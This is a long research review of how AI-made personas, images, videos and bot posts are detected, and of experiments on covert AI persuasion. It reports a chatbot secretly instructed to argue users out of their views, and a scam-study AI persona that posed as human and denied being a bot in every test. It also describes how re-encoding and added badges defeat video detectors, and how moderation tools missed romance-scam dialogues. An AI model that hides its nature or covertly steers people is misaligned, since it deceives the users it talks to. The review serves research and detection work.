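An investigator can look for signs of AI in a single picture, video or text, in everything an account has posted over time, or in the connections between accounts. Most published tests cover single items, and researchers usually generate the fakes themselves so that they know which items are fake. None of the main tests of 2025 and 2026 measured whether anyone could tell actual AI persona accounts from real people's accounts. Any estimate of how often people or software would recognise a hidden persona therefore has to be inferred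 from other evidence.

### What viewers recognise

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to judge whether pictures were real or AI-made, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and those who tried again hardly improved. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, so people would probably do better on a random sample, but account operators also post only the pictures that turn out well. The participants knew that some pictures were fake and spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each, probably more attention than a picture gets in a feed.

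*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a large online experiment with portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 and reviews earlier studies of AI faces. In some of those studies, viewers rated faces made by GANs, an older type of image generator, as more trustworthy than real ones. In later ones, viewers judged some AI faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did real faces.

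*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which three kinds of training, including a lesson on visible flaws, made people more accurate at identifying AI-generated faces. The faces came from the old StyleGAN generator, so the training may not help with faces from newer generators. The 2026 paper is about r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members examine pictures together. Groups have an advantage with persona accounts because their members may notice different mistakes. Reddit users spotted an Air Force logo on an Army uniform in Jessica Foster's posts, and a dresser in Janie's posts whose number of drawers had changed.

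Viewers did somewhat better with video in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Twenty reviewers watched real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and AI clips that started from the same first frames. They recognised 60.3% of the AI clips but also mistook 22.8% of the real ones for AI. They recognised 75.8% of the clips made with the open-source OmniWeaving, but only 40.7% of those made with Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. About 4% of the AI clips (633) fooled all five people who judged them.

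The percentages could be quite different for persona videos, because a persona usually poses or talks to the camera, while crisis footage is full of movement. False alarms are likely to matter in both cases, since viewers will also accuse more real people as they become more suspicious.

Surveys outside the laboratory usually measure whether people believe a claim, not whether they can tell that the content is AI-made. AI-made videos and messages spread in Japan around a recent lower house election. In a survey by Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan, 51.5% of respondents believed such false news, according to The Decoder. Someone can believe a false claim without looking closely at the video or even seeing it. Janie's viewers, by contrast, mostly agreed that she was AI and kept watching.

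### Software that checks pictures

A picture detector is usually a neural network trained on many photographs and generated pictures. It learns patterns that people can't see, such as how the colours of neighbouring pixels relate to each other. It then gives each new picture a score and flags it as AI-made if the score is above a threshold. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector can fail on pictures from a generator that its training did not cover.

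Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested 15 ready-made detectors on 126,600 pictures from 26 recent generators and an equal number of photographs. The detectors classified between 39% and 55% of the images correctly, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Three of them caught at most one AI picture in 500. The researchers then retrained the detectors on a small sample from the same 26 generators. The accuracy of a design from 2020 rose from 53% to 85%, so outdated training pictures seem to have been a bigger problem than outdated methods.

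Platforms also shrink and compress uploads, which damages the traces of AI generation. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a contest in which they applied up to five random distortions, such as blur, noise or compression, to half of the test pictures. They scored the 20 competing teams by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI picture a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

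Both of these tests used pictures that researchers had generated or collected for the purpose, as most earlier ones did. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) makes the same criticism and takes its test pictures from posts on X to which users had attached corrections. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also collected pictures that had circulated online. Automated searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media found candidates, and people then checked the evidence that AI had made or altered each one. The researchers combined the resulting 600 AI pictures with 638 photographs of similar subjects and scored 24 detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI pictures caught and the share of photographs accepted.

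| Detector and measure | Easier material | Harder material |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues' own detector, accuracy | 88.5% on generators from its training | 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections |
| The same detector, accuracy | About 88% on sharp pictures | About 60% after a moderate blur |
| Contest winner, AUC | 0.997 on unaltered pictures | 0.972 on distorted pictures |
| Ninth-placed team, AUC | 0.995 on unaltered pictures | 0.834 on distorted pictures |
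| PE-518, a detector in Yu and colleagues' test, balanced accuracy | 95.0% on average in eight earlier benchmarks | 60.6% on circulating pictures |

The contest winners combined six large networks and trained them on millions of pictures, many of them deliberately distorted. The ninth-placed team's detector was nearly as good on unaltered pictures but much worse on distorted ones, so a high score on unaltered pictures is a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a social network. The runner-up's system checked about 2.2 pictures a second on one high-end chip. A platform that received 100 million pictures a day would need just over 500 of these chips, which a large company can afford, so cost is not the main obstacle.

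The circulating pictures were the hardest to classify. The ten detectors that analyse only the image caught an average of 28% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. Some of their advantage came from the text around a picture. In 126 cases, Yu and colleagues had both the full post and a version cropped to the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% of the full posts but only 34% of the cropped pictures, because cropping often removed a watermark or a telltale caption.

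General knowledge also helped detect fakes. The model Kimi K3 correctly called a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames fake, partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. This approach works only for personas whose pictures conflict with known facts, as with a picture of Jessica Foster with Vladimir Putin. It does not help with a picture of an unknown nurse in her kitchen, which no news report contradicts.

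The 600 pictures include only fakes that somebody had documented, so they are not a random sample of AI pictures online. A general-purpose model's training data may include the reports that exposed these fakes, which would improve its score. Some of the pictures are real photographs with small edits, which are harder to detect than a fully generated picture of a woman. Two of the researchers, Yu and Lan, were on the team that won the contest, but their winning system is not among the 24 detectors, so its performance on circulating pictures is unknown.

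### Videos after people share them

Sharing weakens the detection of AI videos even more. Liang and colleagues imitated sharing by re-encoding clips, halving their width and height, cutting them to eight frames a second and adding a news-style badge. Detectors trained specifically on AI video caught an average of 46.0% of the original AI clips, 29.9% after re-encoding alone, 7.9% after re-encoding and shrinking, and 1.4% after all four changes. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips lowered the rate from 29.9% to 14.0% without altering the scene, and an operator could add a badge to a persona's videos in seconds.

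Some of the better scores came partly from information other than the images. The detector Skyra receives a time label with each frame. Its best version had a balanced accuracy of 74.5% on the 633 clips that had fooled every reviewer, but this fell to 53.7% when the researchers replaced the times with plain frame numbers, so most of its apparent skill came from the time labels.

A platform may do better than these figures suggest, because it can check the file the operator uploads before compressing it. Outside researchers, and any second platform where somebody reposts the clip, have only the compressed copy.

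### One post or twenty

Single captions and replies are hard to judge because they are so short. In June 2026, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues published detectors trained on AI imitations of real people in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They started with messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each user, one language model wrote a short profile based on earlier messages. Two others, from Google and Alibaba, then wrote the reply the user might have given in a later discussion, at about the same length as the real reply. Some imitations also drew on the user's replies in similar discussions.

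The researchers removed easy clues, such as long dashes that the user had never typed. The final dataset had 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages. The best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on messages from users who were not in its training data. It did better with messages of more than 150 characters (0.99) than with those under 50 (0.92). It did worse when the imitation had drawn on the user's earlier replies.

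The researchers tested real accounts using Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter bots whose posts had revealed that AI was writing them. On single posts, the AUC fell to about 0.72. When the researchers averaged the scores of all posts by the same account, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97.

Averaging helps because random errors cancel out. If the scores of human and AI posts form two bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.72 means that their centres are d = 0.82 standard deviations apart. The average of n independent posts varies √n times less than a single post, so the AUC becomes Φ(d√n / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 20 posts this gives 0.995. The measured AUC was 0.97, about what ten independent posts would give, presumably because posts by the same account resemble each other.

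Of the data used in these tests, Fox8-23 comes closest to real persona accounts, but its bots were unusually easy to recognise and predate current language models. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors could do much worse against newer bots, and they advise against banning accounts automatically on the basis of their software. Detecting AI-written text also doesn't show whether a persona is invented, because real people may have chatbots write their captions and operators of synthetic personas may write captions themselves.

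### Rare fakes and false alarms

When fakes are rare, even a very accurate detector is wrong about most of the pictures it flags. Malkamäki and colleagues cite a 2024 study of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures, which found that about 0.052%, or roughly 7,800, were AI-made. Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. It would correctly flag about 7,700 pictures and wrongly flag about 150,000, so only about 5% of its flags would be right.

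If p is the share of pictures that are AI-made, r is the share of those that a detector catches and f is the share of real pictures that it wrongly flags, then the share of its flags that are correct is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). At p = 0.052%, even a detector that caught 99% of AI-made pictures would have to wrongly flag no more than about one real picture in 1,900 for at least half of its flags to be correct.

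No detector in Yu and colleagues' test was as good as the one in this example. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rates, about 2% of the flags on those profile pictures would be right. Its flags would be right much more often on posts that are already suspicious. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' keyword searches, 43 of 400 posts were deepfakes, and in a group like that about 82% of Gemini's flags would be right.

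The 0.052% figure is for profile pictures on one platform a few years ago, and the share on Instagram or TikTok today is probably higher. Real people also use AI-made portraits, so an account with one isn't necessarily a synthetic persona.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If an independent test with the same error rates were run on everything the first one flagged, about 7,600 AI pictures and 1,500 real ones would remain flagged, and 84% of the flags would be right. A second picture detector may not be independent enough, because a heavily retouched photograph could fool both. An account's history and its links to other accounts are more promising as a second check because they don't depend on the pixels.

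### Signs in the account and its network

Most signs that an account belongs to an invented person also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Case where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No record of the person elsewhere | "Keenan Ramsey", unknown to her supposed employers and university | A private person, or a user who withholds her name |
| The same face or caption on several accounts | Pro-Trump personas on TikTok | Somebody stole a real person's pictures, or people copied a popular caption |
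| Posts at odd hours for the stated location | American Patriot, which posted all night until its operator changed the schedule | Night work or scheduled posts |
| A new name and subject | Prawilne_Polki, which changed from entertainment to Polexit | An ordinary change of interest |
| Links to the same shop or site | 23 Instagram accounts of AI-made women that appeared to promote one gambling site | Unconnected people who earn commission from the same seller |

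*Impression Zombies* measures some of these signs on X by comparing 993 accounts that swarm under popular Japanese posts with 4,504 ordinary ones. The swarming accounts averaged 42.9 posts a day, and the ordinary ones 14.0. Among accounts less than 500 days old, the averages were 87.2 and 13.6. About a third of the swarming accounts followed nearly as many accounts as followed them, compared with 15% of ordinary accounts, which suggests follow-back schemes.

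The swarming accounts were busiest at 3 p.m. Japanese time, three hours after ordinary users' peak. Many of them wrote in English or Hindi, and noon in India is 3:30 p.m. in Japan, so many of the operators may have been posting from India around midday. The steady daily rhythm also suggests that the accounts were not fully automated.

Part of the comparison is circular. The annotators chose the swarming accounts partly because their names and profiles were not in Japanese, so the English phrase "follow back" was naturally much more common in those profiles. These accounts were also not personas. The researchers' software classified about 92% of replies correctly by checking whether each reply made sense under the original post, which doesn't help with a persona that posts on its own page. Counting posts wouldn't help much either, since Emily Hart's operator spent at most an hour a day on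 her posts.

An operator can also remove some of the signs, as American Patriot's operator did with the account's posting times. Checking for links between accounts mainly catches operators who run several personas and reuse their material. A lone persona with an original face and her own shop has no such links to find.

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one. If three signs were each 20 times as common among personas as among real accounts, and independent of each other, together they would multiply the odds by 8,000. An account that started at one chance in 1,900 would then be about four times as likely to be a persona as not. The 20 is an assumption, because nobody has measured these ratios for personas. Malkamäki and colleagues advise investigators to combine evidence from the content, the account and its connections.

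The pro-Trump personas reported by The New York Times shared characters and captions. According to The Decoder, groups of accounts also used the same sound effects, and some followed each other. Together, these signs make a coincidence unlikely, but beginners who had bought the same templates might also follow each other to grow. Malkamäki and colleagues also warn that many people may post similar things at the same time because they are reacting to the same event.

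A shared link is useful evidence of a common operator only if few other accounts have it. All but one of the half-dozen celebrity-picture accounts that Indicator found had a profile on Fanvue, but so do many models whose owners openly say they are AI-made. The same affiliate code or obscure shop on six accounts would be much better evidence.

According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, platforms have made it harder to obtain data about accounts beyond their posts, so outsiders now have less material for such comparisons.

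### What platforms remove and what outsiders can check

Most of the removals that platforms have confirmed came after someone outside the company sent a list of accounts or asked about them. Examples include the fake sales staff on LinkedIn and Jessica Foster on Instagram.

These cases show that platforms often act when someone gives them account names, but not how many personas the platforms find themselves or how many remain. Indicator blamed the rapid growth of the celebrity-picture accounts on weak enforcement of Instagram's rules on AI labels and authenticity. That assessment came before the September 2026 rule on AI-made people, so it doesn't cover how well Instagram enforces the new rule.

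Anyone with a list of account names can check a month later which accounts have disappeared, but not who closed them. Outsiders can estimate how much a platform misses by planting examples, as NATO's researchers did with bought followers, Rijsbosch and colleagues with AI pictures, and Olivia Moore with one persona, Janie. To measure how well Instagram detects unlabelled personas, researchers could run a hundred of them for three months and count how many Instagram stops recommending. This would break Instagram's rules and deceive followers, so a university ethics board might well refuse permission. Instagram could run the same test itself and publish the result.

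Researchers could not use planted personas to measure how many real people a platform wrongly flags. Instagram lets account owners appeal a flag, and if it published how many profiles it flagged and how many appeals succeeded, outsiders could estimate a minimum error rate. The true rate would be higher, since some people never appeal. If Instagram checked ten million real people and wrongly flagged 1%, it would stop recommending 100,000 of them to strangers until they won an appeal or labelled themselves as AI.

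## Experiments on whether a trusted persona persuades

Someone who buys a fitness model's account to post about politics hopes that followers who trust her advice on exercise will also trust her on immigration. Subscriber counts don't show whether they do, since people who stay after an account changes identity may not believe, or even watch, what it posts next. To be persuaded, a follower has to receive the new message and then accept it. Researchers have tested these steps with chatbots, human creators and virtual influencers, and once with a hidden AI persona in private chats.

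Many of these experiments report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If a message moves opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, the average person who received it agrees with it more than about 64% of the people who didn't receive it. With an effect of 0.034, the figure is about 51%, barely above the 50% expected with no effect.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

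The best test of slow, hidden persuasion by AI took place in the summer of 2026 and is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with most of ChatGPT's features, including web search, voice and a daily news digest. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For four weeks, participants used the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

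On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups. For 1,422, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only if the conversation had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that argued against their view directly.

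After eight weeks, opinions in the group with the secret instruction had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign that one was building up. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that the secretly instructed chatbot would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

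This comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight after the chat. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the quiet effect was so small. In an earlier experiment on the same platform, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly argued the positive side to some of them. The effect of those arguments fell from 0.168 to 0.101 in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 shrank at the same rate, it would be about 0.22, still more than six times the quiet effect.

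### Why openings were scarce

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the quiet group to come across an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economic news story in every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the group, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

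People rarely talked to the chatbot about anything related to basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on everyday subjects and few Americans have firm views on it, but only 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and another 4.5% about everyday money and work. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot instructed to argue about abortion would have had far fewer chances to do so. Raising basic income more often would also have made users suspicious. The researchers had another AI model check each mention, and deleted a closing paragraph if it seemed forced.

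The scarcity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the small effect. The secret instruction raised the share of participants who received an argument on the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among participants who received such an argument because of the instruction, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose usual topics offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

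One likely reason is that the arguments were short. The sentences about basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open chat. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among participants who had an opening within a day of the final survey, but 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. These groups depend on what participants chose to talk about, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

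A persona's operator can post about politics without waiting for followers to raise the subject. Emily Hart's operator posted against abortion and immigration every day, whatever her followers wanted to discuss. Far more than 3.4% of a persona's posts can be political, though the platform may not show every post to every follower, and followers can scroll past. Getting followers to accept the message could be just as hard, because a caption under a picture is much more like a passing mention than a sustained argument.

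The experiment also gives a weak hint that trust makes people easier to persuade. The quiet arguments moved participants who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). The participants were also trusting a tool, knowing that it was an AI system, that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material.

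Some of them noticed the bias. The quiet group was more likely than people who had the ordinary chatbot to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). But they used it about as much as the others during the eight weeks, perhaps because they earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, an incentive that a persona's followers don't have.

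### Seven days with an invented friend

Only one of these experiments used a hidden AI persona, and it concerned fraud. In romance-baiting scams, operators befriend people by text over weeks or months, then press them to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to write the messages. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust, and senior specialists then took over to get the money.

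All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI access.

To find out whether AI could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly from one university community, and told them they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was a software agent running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It posed as, for example, a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai. The software broke long replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and sent a message if the participant had been silent for a while. The agent and the human partners followed the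 same seven-day plan, which the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks.

The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 (46%) installed it for the AI partner, and four (18%) did for the human.

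With so few people, the AI partner's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which could account for part of the difference. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training who chatted as part of their normal job, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, so those who remained may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would.

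The 46% is also not comparable with Velez and colleagues' 0.034. Someone can install a free app in a minute as a favour to a friend without believing anything new, but a person who turns against basic income has to give up a view, which nobody would do just to be polite. The AI partner also made a single direct request after giving one person its full attention for a week, while Velez and colleagues' chatbot slipped in a sentence now and then.

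Gressel and colleagues' result is more relevant to an operator who sells subscriptions or supplements, because the operator also needs followers to do something small for someone they like, while Velez and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to a propagandist who wants to change followers' opinions. Political requests that need no change of opinion, such as asking people who already agree to share a post, fall between these cases, and neither experiment tested them.

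Gressel and colleagues also tested whether moderation software would catch such a scam, using 250 AI-written dialogues that each covered a week of friendly contact. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. None of the tools recognised a romance scam, and every flag was for something harmless, such as affectionate teasing classed as harassment. Llama Guard had caught 97.6% of fake tax demands, which contain threats, but the early weeks of a romance scam contain only friendly messages. Such software would find equally little in a persona's months of friendly posts.

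The researchers also asked the persona five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In all 300 tests, the model kept pretending to be human, as instructed.

### Human creators who mix in politics

The largest experiment on trust in online personalities used real creators. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five creators who were new to them from August to December 2024. Some participants got progressive creators who posted mainly about politics, while others got creators who posted about subjects such as food, fashion or comedy and occasionally made an educational video with a progressive slant. A comparison group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. The researchers paid some participants in each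 group up to $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators. Those participants did watch, so the main results concern them.

Shortly before the election, participants who followed either type of progressive creator held policy views 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than participants who followed non-political creators. The mostly apolitical creators had about as large an effect as the political ones with only a quarter as much political content, so each of their political videos seems to have had a much larger effect. Participants also rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy than the political ones. The effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their creators.

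This is the best evidence that creators can change the politics of an audience that follows them for other subjects, but the effect is smaller than it first looks. The policy views of both progressive groups were only 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed no new creators, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the gap between the progressive groups and people who followed non-political creators opened because the latter moved to the right, perhaps because they spent more time on social media that leaned further right than they did. By January, the gap in survey answers had disappeared.

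A test with real money produced clearer results. In January, the researchers let participants allocate $100 between charities and political causes, and paid out 50 of the allocations. In the group that had followed nobody new, 61% chose at least one liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people who had followed the mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those who had followed the political ones.

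In this experiment, too, participants got to know the creators and saw their occasional political videos in the same months, so the experiment did not test what happens when a creator earns trust with nonpolitical videos and only later turns to politics. The creators were also real people who probably cared about the subjects of most of their political videos. Chmel and colleagues think their results may understate creators' influence, because people who choose to follow someone usually feel closer to them than people who are paid to.

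Real creators sometimes change subject abruptly. *Unexpected Voices* (2026) analyzes millions of Instagram posts and comments from chefs before and after the start of the Israel–Hamas war. Some chefs whose identity connected them to the conflict began adding political comments to their cooking posts. These posts attracted more engagement overall, but the chefs' loyal followers withdrew, even those who shared the chef's politics, and they withdrew more as a chef became more political.

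Because this was not an experiment, other changes during the war could explain some of the withdrawal. Still, it suggests that the YouTube channels that grew after changing identity could have been losing the regular viewers whose trust a buyer is paying for. The chefs had a visible reason to speak, but an invented nurse who suddenly starts posting about a foreign war has none unless the operator first writes one into her life story.

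The two studies suggest that a persona's operator would do better to post about politics occasionally than to change the subject completely, though neither included an operator who tried both.

### Bonds with invented characters

Both groups of researchers explain their results partly by parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that followers form with media figures. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Horton and Wohl introduced the idea to describe how audiences felt about television and radio personalities, including fictional ones. The relationship is less one-sided with a chatbot, which can answer, or with a persona whose operator uses software to draft replies to subscribers.

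Hwang and colleagues followed 110 people who already had AI companions, chatbots they used as friends or partners. Once a week for four weeks, the participants talked to a plain chatbot the researchers had made. At first they saw it very differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People who saw their own companion as more human-like also tended to see the new chatbot that way. If persona followers behave similarly, a buyer who replaces one invented woman with another may lose less of the followers' attachment than expected. But people who already use AI companions probably form such attachments unusually quickly, and the participants still had their old companions.

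Studies of virtual influencers have looked at whether these bonds sell products. *When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia*, a 2026 survey about food made from ingredients that would otherwise go to waste, found that people who saw a virtual influencer as likeable, authentic and open about herself reported a stronger parasocial relationship with her and a greater intention to buy what she recommended. The link was weaker among people who distrusted new food technology. The paper describes these results as associations. People who like the products may warm to whoever recommends them, and people who say in a survey that they intend to buy something may not buy it.

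Du and You (2026), in *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising*, tracked the eyes of 120 students in South Korea as they viewed an Instagram-style advertisement for an invented brand of vitamin C, with either a human or a virtual influencer. The students tended to look more at the virtual influencers, but they liked the advertisement better and were more inclined to buy when the influencer was human. The longer they looked at a human face, the better they thought of the advertisement, and this link was weaker for virtual faces.

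The researchers picked influencers the students were unlikely to know, so the experiment measured first impressions rather than the effect of months of following. Each group had only 60 students. They took part in late 2023, when most virtual influencers were easier to recognise as artificial than a persona made today, and the researchers attribute the result partly to faces that look almost but not quite human. A persona whose followers take her for a real woman might do as well as the human influencers.

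*Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* reports that some researchers found people trust virtual influencers less than human ones, while others found similar engagement, perhaps because the characters are a novelty. In *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, Chaudhry et al. (2026) compare comments on matched pairs of virtual and human influencers. They warn that even matched accounts differ in content and audience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being virtual.

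Most of this research concerns characters that followers can know are invented. Followers of Lil Miquela, for example, may trust the company behind her or enjoy her as fiction. *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, a review, distinguishes the visible character from the people who operate it, and this distinction matters most when an account gets a new operator. Followers of a persona presented as a real person can't judge her operator, because they don't know there is one.

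### Disclosing the AI and disclosing the aim

Laws and platform rules on synthetic personas mostly require that people know AI is involved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that knowledge protects them. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one position. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade, but participants knew it came from a campaign promoting the policy.

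One group of participants received no notice. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
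| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had seen the label, since 97.8% of those who got it remembered it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. Revealing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. The researchers estimated that it reduced the shift for all 60 issues, and it also made participants view the campaign less favourably. Because the card revealed the position, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

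Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the result doesn't show whether labels help in feeds, where people may not otherwise know who made a post. A persona's followers may believe she is real, so a label could come as a surprise. In an earlier sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, telling customers the seller was an AI system cut purchases by more than 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026).

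*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 other experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI also lowered trust. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected that AI had been used, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. People also rated the same paintings lower on beauty and meaning when a label attributed them to AI. This loss of trust appears where people believe that some of the content around them is AI-made and some isn't, which is a fair description of Instagram.

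The results on persuasion and on trust may fit together because chatbots and personas persuade in different ways. The chatbots in the political experiments persuade mainly with arguments and evidence, whose quality doesn't change when the reader learns that a machine wrote them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which labelling written political messages as AI-made didn't make them less persuasive, and in which chatbots changed minds about equally whether people thought they were talking to a human or a machine. A persona relies more on who it seems to be. The relative who defended "Dr. Valentine" did so because Valentine appeared to be a doctor, and an AI label would take that reason away. If this explanation is right, an honest AI label should harm a persona more than a chatbot, but nobody has tested this on a persona's own followers.

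Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label doesn't show who runs the account, whether someone has bought it, or what the owner wants followers to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend adding the account's aim to the label, and cite an EU regulation on political advertising that requires advertisers to name their sponsors. They also note that the reliability of such a disclosure, like that of a creator's own AI label, depends on the person who makes it.

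Software could in principle reveal the operator's aim without the operator's help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful choice, such as taking high risks with their money. About half used an interface that highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who had no warnings.

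The warnings were accurate because the researchers took them from the chatbot's plan. They had also tried using a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, as an outsider would have to, but it agreed with human judges hardly more often than chance. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. So a platform could not yet give followers reliable warnings of this type about a persona, even with all the persona's posts and messages.

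### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have followed people who believed for months that a synthetic persona was real and then saw its message change. Each study above covers part of that situation.

| Study | Who tried to persuade | What the audience believed | Contact before the persuasion | Change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | A chatbot | That it was AI | Four weeks | From everyday tasks to basic income |
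| Gressel and colleagues | An AI persona in a private chat | That it was human | Six days | From friendship to an app |
| Chmel and colleagues | Human creators | That they were human | None; the creators mixed in politics from the start | None |
| *Unexpected Voices* | Human chefs | That they were human | Varied | From cooking to cooking with politics |
| Du and You | Human and virtual influencers | Students were unlikely to know them | None | None |
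| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | A chatbot | That it was AI | None | None |

The missing experiment would be hard to run. Researchers who compare two groups with a single survey need about 15.7 / d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is roughly 1,570 people per group for an effect of 0.1, about what Chmel and colleagues found, and about 13,600 for an effect of 0.034. Velez and colleagues needed far fewer because they had asked participants about basic income several times beforehand and could adjust for their earlier answers. The researchers would also have to operate a convincing persona for months, keep thousands of participants interested in it, and persuade an ethics board to allow the deception.

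Researchers could avoid most of the deception by having a virtual influencer whose followers know she is invented change what she talks about. That would measure whether a parasocial bond carries over to a new subject, but not how much this depends on followers believing she is real. They could also repeat the analysis of the chefs with personas that operators have already redirected. If someone saved the comments, researchers could check whether the people who admired a nurse persona's ice-fishing pictures were still commenting after she started posting about abortion, and whether they agreed with her.

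## What the evidence implies for autonomous AI agents

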